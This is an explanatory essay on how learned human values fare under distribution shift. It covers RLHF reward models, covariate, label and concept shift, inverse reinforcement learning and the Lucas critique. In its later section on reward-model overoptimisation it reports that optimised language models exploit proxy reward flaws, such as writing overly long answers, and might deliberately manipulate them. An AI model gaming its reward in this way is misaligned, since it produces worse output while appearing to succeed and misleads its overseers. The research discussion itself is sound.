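# What stays fixed when learned human values are applied in new situations

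## What can change when learned values meet new situations?

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people value from evidence such as their choices, ratings and corrections, instead of following rules that a programmer writes. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a language model (a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece) into an assistant that follows instructions and avoids harmful replies. People judge a sample of the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The developers then train the assistant to give answers that the second model predicts people would judge favourably.

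Values are learned from judgments that particular people made about particular cases at a particular time. The learned values may fit the cases users later bring to the assistant badly, for different reasons. The new cases may be of a kind that was rare in training, even though people would judge each of them as the raters would have. Or people may now judge the same cases differently. Statistics has names for such changes, and they apply fairly well to values, except that label shift fits awkwardly.

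### From judgements to a reward model

The training data usually consists of choices between two responses to the same prompt. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. A rater who picks the polite draft adds one comparison to the data.

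From many such comparisons developers build a reward model, which gives every response a number r, its score. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links scores to choices:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. One way to derive the formula is to assume that a rater perceives each score with some random error and picks whichever response looks better. The formula follows exactly if the errors are independent and have the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. Because the errors are random, a rater may choose differently on two readings of the same pair. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the formula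 as a useful approximation of human preferences, and there is little need to assume more than that.

Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. In practice, they minimise the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons, where r is the model's score for a response. The loss for a comparison is 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3 points and 3.05 when it trails by 3, so confident errors raise the average a lot. The data still do not fully determine the scores, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Zeng and colleagues point out that a unique solution requires knowing the score of one reference response.

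In the last step, the assistant generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. As this training changes the assistant, its responses may become unlike any that the raters compared. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies this problem as "distribution shift".

Nothing in the formula allows for change on the human side. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the usual assumption as a stable target: for each prompt and pair of responses there is one fixed probability that people prefer a to b, and each recorded choice is a noisy sample of it. They then write down an alternative in which the scores depend on the rater's state s, such as attention or distress during the work:

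P(a preferred to b, in state s) = sigmoid(r(a|s) − r(b|s))

The reward model is fitted only to the average of this probability over whatever states the raters were in. More data will average out states that vary independently around a stable centre, but no amount of data removes the effect of states that push judgements in the same direction for a long period. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not measured the size of the effect in any deployed system. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) observes that standard fitting also treats preferences as constant over time, so a real change in preference during data collection looks like rater noise.

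### Two ways to divide the same data

Call what a person judges the case, x, and the verdict the judgement, y. A case may be a described situation, or a prompt together with its candidate responses. (Papers on language models often write x for the prompt and y for the response, which is a different division.) The joint distribution P(y, x) gives the frequency of each combination of case and verdict, and probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

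P(y, x) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

P(x) is the mix of cases. P(y|x), the probability of y given x, is the judgement function, which gives the probability of each verdict for a given case. In the other split, P(y) is the mix of verdicts and P(x|y) is the mix of cases that receive each verdict. Both equations are always true, but the choice between them matters when we want to hold one factor fixed and let the other vary.

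Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, let the direction of cause decide. In some problems x causes y. Their example is credit card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In others y causes x, as when a disease produces the symptoms from which a doctor infers it. Human judgement looks like the fraud problem, because people respond to the case in front of them, though how far that secures a stable P(y|x) is a separate matter. With P for the training data and P′ for the new setting, the definitions are:

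- Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distributions: P(y, x) ≠ P′(y, x).
- Covariate shift occurs only where x causes y. The judgement function stays, P(y|x) = P′(y|x), and the mix of cases changes, P(x) ≠ P′(x).
- Label shift, which they call prior probability shift, occurs only where y causes x. Here P(x|y) = P′(x|y) and P(y) ≠ P′(y).
- Concept shift, where x causes y, means that P(y|x) ≠ P′(y|x) while P(x) = P′(x). Where y causes x, it means that P(x|y) ≠ P′(x|y) while P(y) = P′(y).

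(The summary at the end of their paper prints P(y|x) where the definition of prior probability shift has P(x|y), evidently by mistake.) The field needed consistent terms. In 2009 Cieslak and Chawla had defined covariate shift as a change in P(y|x), the reverse of the common meaning, and three years later Chawla co-authored the paper that settled on the common meaning.

These definitions do not cover problems where x causes y and both P(x) and P(y|x) change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list this possibility for completeness, but say the literature passes over it because such shifts are rarer than the others and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve".

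The claim that new cases and different judges rarely arrive together is hard to accept for values, since a system that moves to another country or stays in service for a decade will probably meet both. Similar changes are also mixed together in research on reward models. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on one collection of preferences and tests them on another, a change called "preference-domain shift". The prompts, response style, rater instructions and raters' standards may all differ between the two collections, so a loss of accuracy cannot by itself show which of these changed.

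If the new setting supplies cases but no verdicts, learning the new judgement function requires an assumption that links it to the old one. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) makes the general point that the task has no solution without an assumption about what changes. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a world in which every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight and vice versa, while the pictures stay the same. Studying the pictures would not reveal the switch, but fresh verdicts would, and with enough of them one can learn the new function directly.

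Recent work keeps the division between a shift in P(x) and a shift in P(y|x) but drops some of the restrictions. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, credit the division to Moreno-Torres and colleagues and allow both shifts to occur together. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, define concept shift as a change in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) also changes. This wider definition is more useful for values, because the mix of cases will seldom stay the same while people change their minds.

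### Three routes to the same approval rate

An invented example shows how the definitions work. Raters read a text and a blunt criticism of it, then say whether the criticism is welcome. In the training data, 80% of the texts are casual, such as posts on a hobby blog, and raters say the criticism is welcome for 30% of them. The other 20% are professional, such as grant applications, and raters say it is welcome for 80% of those. Overall, they say it is welcome for 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40% of the texts.

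In deployment the overall rate turns out to be 70%. At least three different histories lead there.

| | Casual / professional texts | Approval, casual | Approval, professional | Casual share of all approvals | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80 / 20 | 30% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| New mix of texts | 20 / 80 | 30% | 80% | 8.6% | 70% |
| New verdict on casual texts | 80 / 20 | 67.5% | 80% | 77.1% | 70% |
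| New balance of verdicts | 70 / 30 | 60% | 93.3% | 60% | 70% |

Perhaps the assistant's customers are now mostly office workers, and the mix of texts has reversed to 20% casual and 80% professional. The overall figure is then 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 80% = 70%. This is covariate shift, since the mix of texts has changed but people's preferences have not.

Alternatively, the texts may be unchanged while people have grown more tolerant of bluntness in casual writing, raising approval there from 30% to 67.5%. Overall approval is then 0.8 × 67.5% + 0.2 × 80% = 70%. This is concept shift in both the strict 2012 sense and the wider one.

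In label shift, the overall approval rate changes, but the mix of casual and professional texts within the approvals and within the disapprovals stays fixed. Out of 100 training texts, raters approved of the criticism in 24 casual and 16 professional ones, and disapproved in 56 casual and 4 professional ones. Casual texts therefore make up 60% of the approvals and 93.3% of the disapprovals. If those shares stay fixed and there are now 70 approvals and 30 disapprovals, the approvals consist of 42 casual and 28 professional texts, and the disapprovals of 28 casual and 2 professional ones. Professional texts rise from 20% to 30% of the total. The approval rate rises from 30% to 60% for casual texts and from 80% to 93.3% for professional ones.

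*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives a correction formula that produces the same figures. The formula multiplies the old probability of each verdict, given the case, by the ratio of that verdict's new overall frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Overall approval has gone from 40% to 70%, a factor of 1.75, and disapproval from 60% to 30%, a factor of 0.5. The odds of approval therefore rise 3.5-fold for every kind of text, from 3:7 to 3:2 for casual texts and from 4:1 to 14:1 for professional ones. If the raters had instead chosen between a blunt and a gentle response, the Bradley-Terry gap in favour of the blunt one would have grown by log 3.5, or about 1.25, for both kinds of text.

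Selective recording easily produces this pattern, while it is difficult to picture a change of heart that would follow it so exactly. Suppose that texts and opinions are just as they were in training, but users who welcome the criticism are 3.5 times as likely to leave feedback as users who resent it. The feedback will then show precisely the figures in the last row. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe this kind of selection, which depends only on the verdict, and say it can cause label shift. This case does not strictly meet their definition of label shift, because a verdict on a text does not cause the text. Both P(x) and P(y|x) have changed, which puts the case in the class they thought impossible. Yet anyone who knows how the change came about can fully correct for it using only the 3.5 ratio.

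What a system should do depends on the history. An assistant that has learned the training rates and gives blunt criticism wherever most people would welcome it will give it only on professional texts. If the mix of texts has changed, its predictions for both kinds are still correct and average out at the observed 70%. If people have changed their verdict on casual writing, it now withholds criticism that two thirds of casual writers want. If the figures come from selective feedback, it should not change its behavior, because the true approval rate for casual texts is still 30%, not the apparent 60%. A mistaken diagnosis also does harm. A developer who applies the label-shift correction when only the mix of texts has changed will expect approval of 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 93.3%, or about 87%, when the real figure is 70%.

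The overall rate cannot show which history is true. *Passive learning to address nonstationarity in virtual flow metering applications* (2022) describes the same problem in engineering measurements, where a change in P(x) and a change in P(y|x) look alike if one examines only y. Telling them apart also requires information about the cases.

### What "drift" means

Writing on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, often uses "drift" for all of these changes. Sometimes the word refers to a change in the AI model. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) traces changes in the values that a language model expresses during training, as when a model that was neutral on whether to stop immigration ends up taking a side. This can happen without any change in human opinion. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses the term for the distance between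 a model's written reasoning and ordinary human language.

The people whose judgments are learned can also change. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early study of training on human comparisons, uses "labeler drift" for a gradual shift in the criteria that paid raters apply, as new raters join and the old ones gain practice. The researchers checked for it by including the same type of comparison in most batches, and found that the raters' preferences stayed roughly constant. Labeler drift can change P(y|x) without any single person changing their mind, because P(y|x) describes a group of raters whose membership may change. *Right Now, Wrong Then* uses "preference drift" for a change in people's preferences over time, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) uses "cultural drift" for one of the ways a whole society's values change.

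Statisticians have not used these terms much more strictly. According to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a change in P(y|x) is usually called "real drift" and a change in P(x) "virtual drift" or "data drift", while some papers use "concept shift" only for sudden changes. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) notes that label shift has also been called "global drift". Terms that avoid the word "drift" can be confusing too. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), "reward shift" means the error a reward model makes once the assistant's responses move away from the data the reward model was trained on. This is covariate shift, because human preferences stay fixed.

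From here on, covariate shift means that the mix of cases changes but the judgement function stays the same. Label shift means that the mix of verdicts changes but the kinds of case found under each verdict stay the same. Concept shift means that people judge the same case differently, whether or not the mix of cases also changes. It does not include changes in recorded frequencies that come only from selective feedback. Concept drift is concept shift over time, whether sudden or slow. Reward-model drift is growing disagreement between a reward model and the people it represents, whatever the cause.

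## Why expect judgement given the situation to be the stable part?

Covariate shift is the most manageable of these changes, because what a system has learned about people's verdicts stays true. The usual reason for expecting such stability is causal. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, set out the argument for prediction in general. Applied to human judgement, it has three premises:

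1. The case causes the judgement.
2. Nothing else causes both the case and the judgement.
3. The mechanism that turns cases into judgements does not depend on how often each kind of case occurs.

If these hold, a change in P(x) gives no reason to expect a change in P(y|x), and the old judgement function is the best available guess about the new setting. People's standards may still change at the same time for an unrelated reason, so the argument supports only a default assumption. It also concerns people's actual verdicts, and a reward model may need retraining even if those stay the same. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a model fitted to limited data may favour a simple function that works well only where the training cases were common.

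### How well the premises fit human judges

It is hard to dispute that the case causes the judgement, unless developers include something in the record of the case that happened after the judgement, such as the user's thanks or complaint.

A more serious worry is that the situation and the judgement may share a common cause. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical treatment and recovery, both of which depend on how ill the patient is. Suppose, using invented figures, that the treatment raises the chance of recovery from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 30% to 40% in severe ones, and that doctors treat 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones. If half of all patients are severely ill, 50% of treated patients recover. If only a fifth are severely ill, 65% do. The treatment works as before, but anyone who records only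 treatment and recovery will see P(y|x) change. Users who bring their own texts to an assistant could produce the same pattern, because experienced writers may both write more grant applications and welcome more bluntness. Developers can remove this link from the training data by assigning texts to raters at random, but they cannot remove it in later use.

The remaining claim is that the mechanism does not depend on the mix of cases. Schölkopf and colleagues call this the independence of mechanism and input, meaning that P(effect|cause) contains no information about P(cause), and a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. They find this plausible for "a mechanism of nature that does not care what we feed into it". Their example is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin copies of their genes. Genomes differ between species, but the splicing machinery may be much the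 same, so a causal model learned on one species has a fair chance of working on another.

The premise has a testable consequence. If the mix of cases holds no information about the verdicts, even many extra cases without verdicts should not help predict verdicts. Unlabelled examples can help in what Schölkopf and colleagues call anticausal prediction, where one infers a cause from its effect. For example, someone who intends to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, and a program that reads digits infers the intention from the image. Images of the same digit tend to cluster, so unlabelled images can reveal something about the labels.

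To check this, they re-examined other researchers' published results. Extra unlabelled inputs reduced the error in all seven regression data sets they classed as anticausal (p = 0.016, the lowest value a two-sided test of this kind can give with seven data sets). In the nine they classed as causal, there was usually little improvement (p = 0.65). This is encouraging, but they classified the data sets themselves, and nine data sets without a clear gain cannot establish that there is none.

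For human judges this is the weakest premise of the three. A person who rates two hundred texts remembers the earlier ones, gets used to them and compares new ones with them. In some experiments, changing the mix of cases changed people's verdicts on the same case. Organisations adapt too. If a new kind of request causes trouble, a developer may rewrite the instructions to raters, which may also change verdicts on old kinds of request. A cell's splicing machinery has no comparable memory. Verdicts could depend on the mix of cases only slightly during one afternoon of rating but considerably over ten years of use, so the premise is probably safer over short periods.

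### When values cause the evidence

Often a system has to infer people's values from their behaviour. Values cause behaviour, so the system is predicting a cause from its effect, which is called anticausal prediction. In this case, independence of mechanism and input gives reason to expect P(behaviour|values), the chance of an action given what the person wants, to stay stable, but not P(values|behaviour), which the system needs.

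Suppose that everyone who objects to eating meat orders the vegetarian dish in a restaurant, and so do 20% of other diners. In a town where 10% of diners object to meat, there is a 36% chance that someone who orders the dish is an objector. In a town where 40% object, the chance is 77%. Diners' values affect their orders in the same way in both towns, but a system that learned to infer values from orders in one town would get the chances wrong in the other. This is label shift, with values in place of verdicts, and it fits here much better than it did for ratings.

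A rating is also behaviour. Predicting someone's rating is causal prediction, but inferring what the rater wants from it is anticausal, because it reasons from effect to cause. A stable P(y|x) is therefore not enough for a developer who hopes that a reward model has captured people's values and not only their likely ratings.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants from how they act. Researchers divide the problem into three parts. The policy, π, is what the person does in each state of the world. The reward, R, is how much they want each outcome. The planner, p, turns the reward into the policy, so p(R) = π, and includes the person's reasoning, habits and biases. Any of the three might be the part to hold fixed in a new environment.

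The policy is the easiest to learn, because one can copy it directly, but it is tied to the environment. A commuter's policy may be to take the bridge every morning. That policy is useless if the bridge closes, but someone who knows that the commuter wants to reach work quickly and avoid tolls can find another route. Ng and Russell introduced the method in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their view that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

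Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16–24%. This is good evidence that behaviour carries information about preferences, but it does not by itself show that those preferences would stay the same if conditions changed.

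### Rewards that fit equally well

Even if people plan perfectly, their behaviour in one environment is not enough to identify their reward. If the commuter gets 1 point for arriving at work, an observer could wrongly conclude that the point is for crossing the bridge. As long as the bridge leads to work and the tunnel leads to a dead end, the bridge is the best choice under both rewards. If roadworks swap the two destinations, the tunnel becomes the best choice under the true reward, but the bridge is still the best choice under the mistaken one.

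This is an instance of a general formula. If r is the true reward, then for any function h that assigns a number to each state, the following reward leads to the same policy:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ h(s′) T(s′|s, a) − h(s)

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ a possible next state and T(s′|s, a) its probability. The sum runs over all possible next states, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step relative to the present one. Setting γ = 1, with h = 1 for the road beyond the bridge and h = 0 everywhere else, gives the mistaken reward in the example. The formula contains the old transition probabilities T, so when these change, r and r_h may no longer lead to the same actions. In effect, r_h rewards a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) notes that reward functions often mix means and ends, and gives a simple example in which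 even a slight mixture leads to very poor results as measured by the true reward.

Ratings can have the same defect. When people compare two short clips of a robot at work, most methods assume that they prefer the clip in which the robot collects more reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the possibility that they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the robot's choices were closer to the best available. The function learned from such comparisons then approximates the advantage, which is how much worse each action is than the best one. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the advantage is the logarithm of the probability of choosing the action, up to scale. The function a developer calls a reward may therefore be a copy of the policy, and depend on the old environment just as the policy does.

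More varied observation solves this part of the problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of behaviour, data from one set of transition probabilities cannot guarantee a reward that works under another. But *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which observing two experts with the same reward in sufficiently different environments is enough to learn a reward that transfers to any environment. Watching the commuter on a morning with the roadworks would show whether they care about the bridge or about work. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues let the learner choose the environments in which it watches the expert. Their method learned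 equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

These results depend on knowing the planner. Villin and colleagues assume that the expert acts optimally apart from random noise of a known size. If that assumption is wrong, their guarantees hold only with an added error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal.

### Wants and weaknesses

We do not know how humans plan, and their planning errors are not random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

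In a less artificial example, an office worker eats a biscuit every afternoon from a jar on the desk. Here are three explanations and what each predicts if someone moves the jar to the kitchen. Walking there subtracts 0.2 points under the first two explanations.

| Reward for eating | Planner | Jar on the desk | Jar in the kitchen | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Chooses the best option | Eats | Fetches a biscuit | Bring biscuits |
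| −1 | Takes any food within reach, otherwise chooses the best option | Eats | Stays at the desk | Remove the jar |
| −1, and +0.2 for walking | Chooses the worst option | Eats | Fetches a biscuit | Remove the jar |

The biscuit lover and the weak-willed dieter behave alike at the desk but differently once the jar is in the kitchen, so a single afternoon of observation would tell them apart. The perverse dieter on the last line wants exactly the opposite of what the biscuit lover wants, but always acts against those wants. These two will therefore do the same thing in every environment, and no observation can tell them apart, even though a helpful system should do different things for them.

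Armstrong and Mindermann show that the perverse dieter can't be dismissed as a needlessly complicated theory. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes very little extra code, so the perverse dieter is about as simple as the biscuit lover. An explanation with a reward of zero and a planner that ignores it is even simpler, or nearly so. They argue, without proving it, that a realistic explanation of human behaviour is longer than these. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects the price people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect on wine is smaller.

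People nevertheless judge each other's wants and weaknesses all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann think they can because they share normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a sensible way of pursuing it, which observation alone cannot supply. This seems right, and it makes the problem less severe, because a developer can simply assume that people do not systematically act against all their wants. The weak-willed dieter is harder to handle, because real people do give in to temptation, and observers disagree about when they have. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so a developer whose assumption about the planner works well in one country may misread people's wants in another.

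The planner can also change while the wants stay the same. A chess beginner loses pieces without wanting to, and plays differently a year later. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer a fixed reward from a person who is still learning to act well. They prove guarantees for some methods and settings and show that no guarantee is possible in others.

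Other researchers start by assuming the stability. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) suppose that experts on the same task may differ in many ways but agree on how likely a given step is to be a good one. They penalise a learned reward for relying on anything that varies between experts, and the resulting reward works better when the environment's dynamics change. The method treats individual preferences as disturbances around one true goal, which is reasonable for several experts at the same physical task but contentious for people who disagree about what is right.

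### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a similar choice in the 1970s. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), now known as the Lucas critique, Lucas attacked the practice of predicting the effects of a new government policy from estimates of how people had responded to past conditions. People's decision rules (what machine learning calls policies) depend on their expectations, which a new government policy changes. The estimated relationships will therefore change just when the government relies on them.

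Lucas's easiest example is consumer spending. People spend a share of the income they expect to last, and they judge how much of a rise will last from how their income has behaved before. Suppose they spend 90% of lasting income, with a discount factor of 0.95, and in estimating that income they give each year 0.6 times the weight of the following year. An economist who put these invented values into Lucas's formula would predict that an extra $1,000 a year will raise spending by $387 in the first year. But if the government announces that the payment is permanent and people believe it, spending rises by $900 at once. The consumers still want what they wanted before. The equation was estimated when they were unsure how long a rise in income would last, and they are sure that this one is permanent.

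The errors can be large. The leading estimates of the time assumed that firms believed a tax credit for investment to be permanent. Lucas calculated that firms would respond about 4.5 times as strongly to a credit typically available one year in six as to one they believed to be permanent.

Lucas's remedy requires something underlying the decision rules to stay fixed. In his model of supply, producers who see their own price rise cannot tell whether demand for their product has grown, which is a reason to produce more, or all prices are rising, which is not. Their response to an unexpected rise in the general price level is the product of two numbers. One reflects technology and people's willingness to work more now and less later. The other is τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected.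 If the variances are equal, this fraction is 0.5. If σ² then triples, the fraction falls to 0.25, and output responds half as much although nobody's tastes have changed. Lucas expected the number for tastes and technology to be "reasonably stable" over time and between similar economies, but he did not test this.

Later economists took up the programme of estimating tastes directly. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little for researchers to predict the effect of a cut from past changes. They therefore used drivers' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their tastes, then calculated how drivers would act under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce emissions. No one could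 have reached these conclusions by copying existing behaviour, but they hold only if drivers' tastes stay the same after the reform.

Not everyone accepted tastes as the stable foundation. Blinder (1983), in *A Skeptical Note on the New Econometrics*, questioned trying to answer Lucas by estimating tastes and technology. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique*, a 2015 post on the blog Uneasy Money, calls it amazing that Lucas and his followers thought their own models were immune to the critique because they supposedly rested only on tastes, technology and resources. Stigler and Becker, by contrast, defended the assumption of stable tastes on methodological grounds.

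The critique also applies to ratings, because the judgement function is closer to a decision rule than to a taste. Suppose raters approve when an assistant tells someone who asks about a persistent cough to see a doctor. They may approve because they want the patient to get well and expect an appointment within days. If the waiting time grows to six months, they may start to prefer advice on what the patient can do at home. They still want the patient to get well, but P(y|x) has changed for every case whose description leaves out the waiting time.

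## How can a reward model fail when human judgement has not changed?

A reward model can match people's verdicts on its training data well and still be wrong about cases that were rare there. Suppose, with invented figures, that people on average give 0 points to answers of 100 words, 2 points to answers of 200 words and 1 point to answers of 300 words, because they like some detail but dislike padding. A developer collects scores for a sample in which 50% of the answers have 100 words, 45% have 200 and 5% have 300, and fits a straight line to them. The line rises by 1.37 points per 100 words. It ranks 200-word answers above 100-word ones, as people do, but it ranks 300-word answers highest. This hardly matters in the sample, where few answers have 300 words. If most answers later have 200 or 300 words, the line will often rank the worse answer higher, even though people still judge answers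 the same way.

A more flexible model could have learned the true pattern from enough 300-word answers. The failure therefore occurs only if the mix of cases changes and the reward model has not learned the judgement function for all cases. In RLHF, the training itself changes the mix by altering the assistant's answers.

### An experiment with a judge that cannot change

It is hard to rule out that human raters' standards have changed as well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ruled this out by replacing the raters with a fixed "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The gold model scored two responses to each prompt, and the higher-scoring one was always labelled as preferred. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 such comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train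 smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to check the results.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one, while the language model itself stays as it was. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. One takes the responses that the optimised model produces, asks how many times likelier each has become, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For best-of-n the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. With d for its square root, the gold score relative to the starting model followed these formulas:

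Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gains and β how quickly they erode, and both numbers differ between the two methods. The second formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The formulas imply that under best-of-n the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond the return point, under either method, optimisation leaves the responses worse by the gold model's unchanged standard than no optimisation would. The proxy's score keeps rising while the gold score falls, which is called reward-model overoptimisation.

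Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance.

Ordinary noise can't explain the decline. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then picking responses with high proxy scores partly means picking lucky noise. Each extra point of proxy score brings an expected V/(V + N) points of gold score, where V is the variance of the gold score and N that of the noise. With equal variances that is half a point. The proxy promises too much, but the gold score still rises with it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses leaving the range on which they had trained the proxy. They, too,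 use answer length as an illustration, and mention that they had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would prefer short ones. (Length is a common example of a spurious feature, one that goes with approval in the training data without being a reason for it.)

This makes RLHF a worse case than most covariate shift. Requests from a new group of customers have no particular connection with the reward model's mistakes. But optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates, so the new cases are concentrated where its scores are much too high.

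Later work found the same curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjust the assistant on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tests reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge. Between training steps 320 and 460, the rating that one such model gave to the assistant rose from 1808 to 1972, while the assistant's rating from a common gold judge fell from 803 to 502. (The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable.)

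A gold model is a convenient stand-in for people, but it leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also warn that their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

### New prompts and new responses

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of shift in RLHF. In prompt shift, users ask about different things. In response shift, the prompts are of the same kind but the responses come from a different source, such as a later version of the assistant. Both are covariate shift as long as people would still judge each case the same way.

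In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) took a reward model that judges English summaries and tested it with the original texts, the summaries or both machine-translated into French, Spanish and German.

| Texts (prompts) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
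| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error is the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right. Translating the summaries reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the texts, and left the model more overconfident. One likely reason translating the texts did less harm is that both summaries are of the same text, so an unfamiliar text may raise or lower both scores together, and the model's choice depends only on the gap between them. Another is that the scores may depend little on the text. When LeVine and colleagues replaced words in the prompts at random, accuracy fell less than they had expected, even once the prompts were complete nonsense.

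The experiment relies on the assumption that the better summary in English is still better in German. That is reasonable for a careful translation, but a translation program may garble one summary more than the other, and part of the loss could then come from a change in which summary is better.

Reward models can also be more sensitive to changes in prompts than to changes in responses. *Reward Auditor* (2025) applied five controlled changes to prompts and five changes of style to responses. On chat questions, the prompt changes moved the accuracy of one model, internlm2-7b-reward, by 16 to 35 percentage points, while the style changes moved it by at most about 5. The accuracy of a newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, moved by up to 15 points for prompts and less than 1 for responses. The harm evidently depends on the kind and size of the shift as well as on whether it affects the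 prompt or the response. Even small changes can matter. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the inputs of leading reward models in ways meant to preserve their meaning or the ranking of the responses, and found all of the models brittle. A change in human values is not a plausible explanation when a paraphrase reverses a model's ranking.

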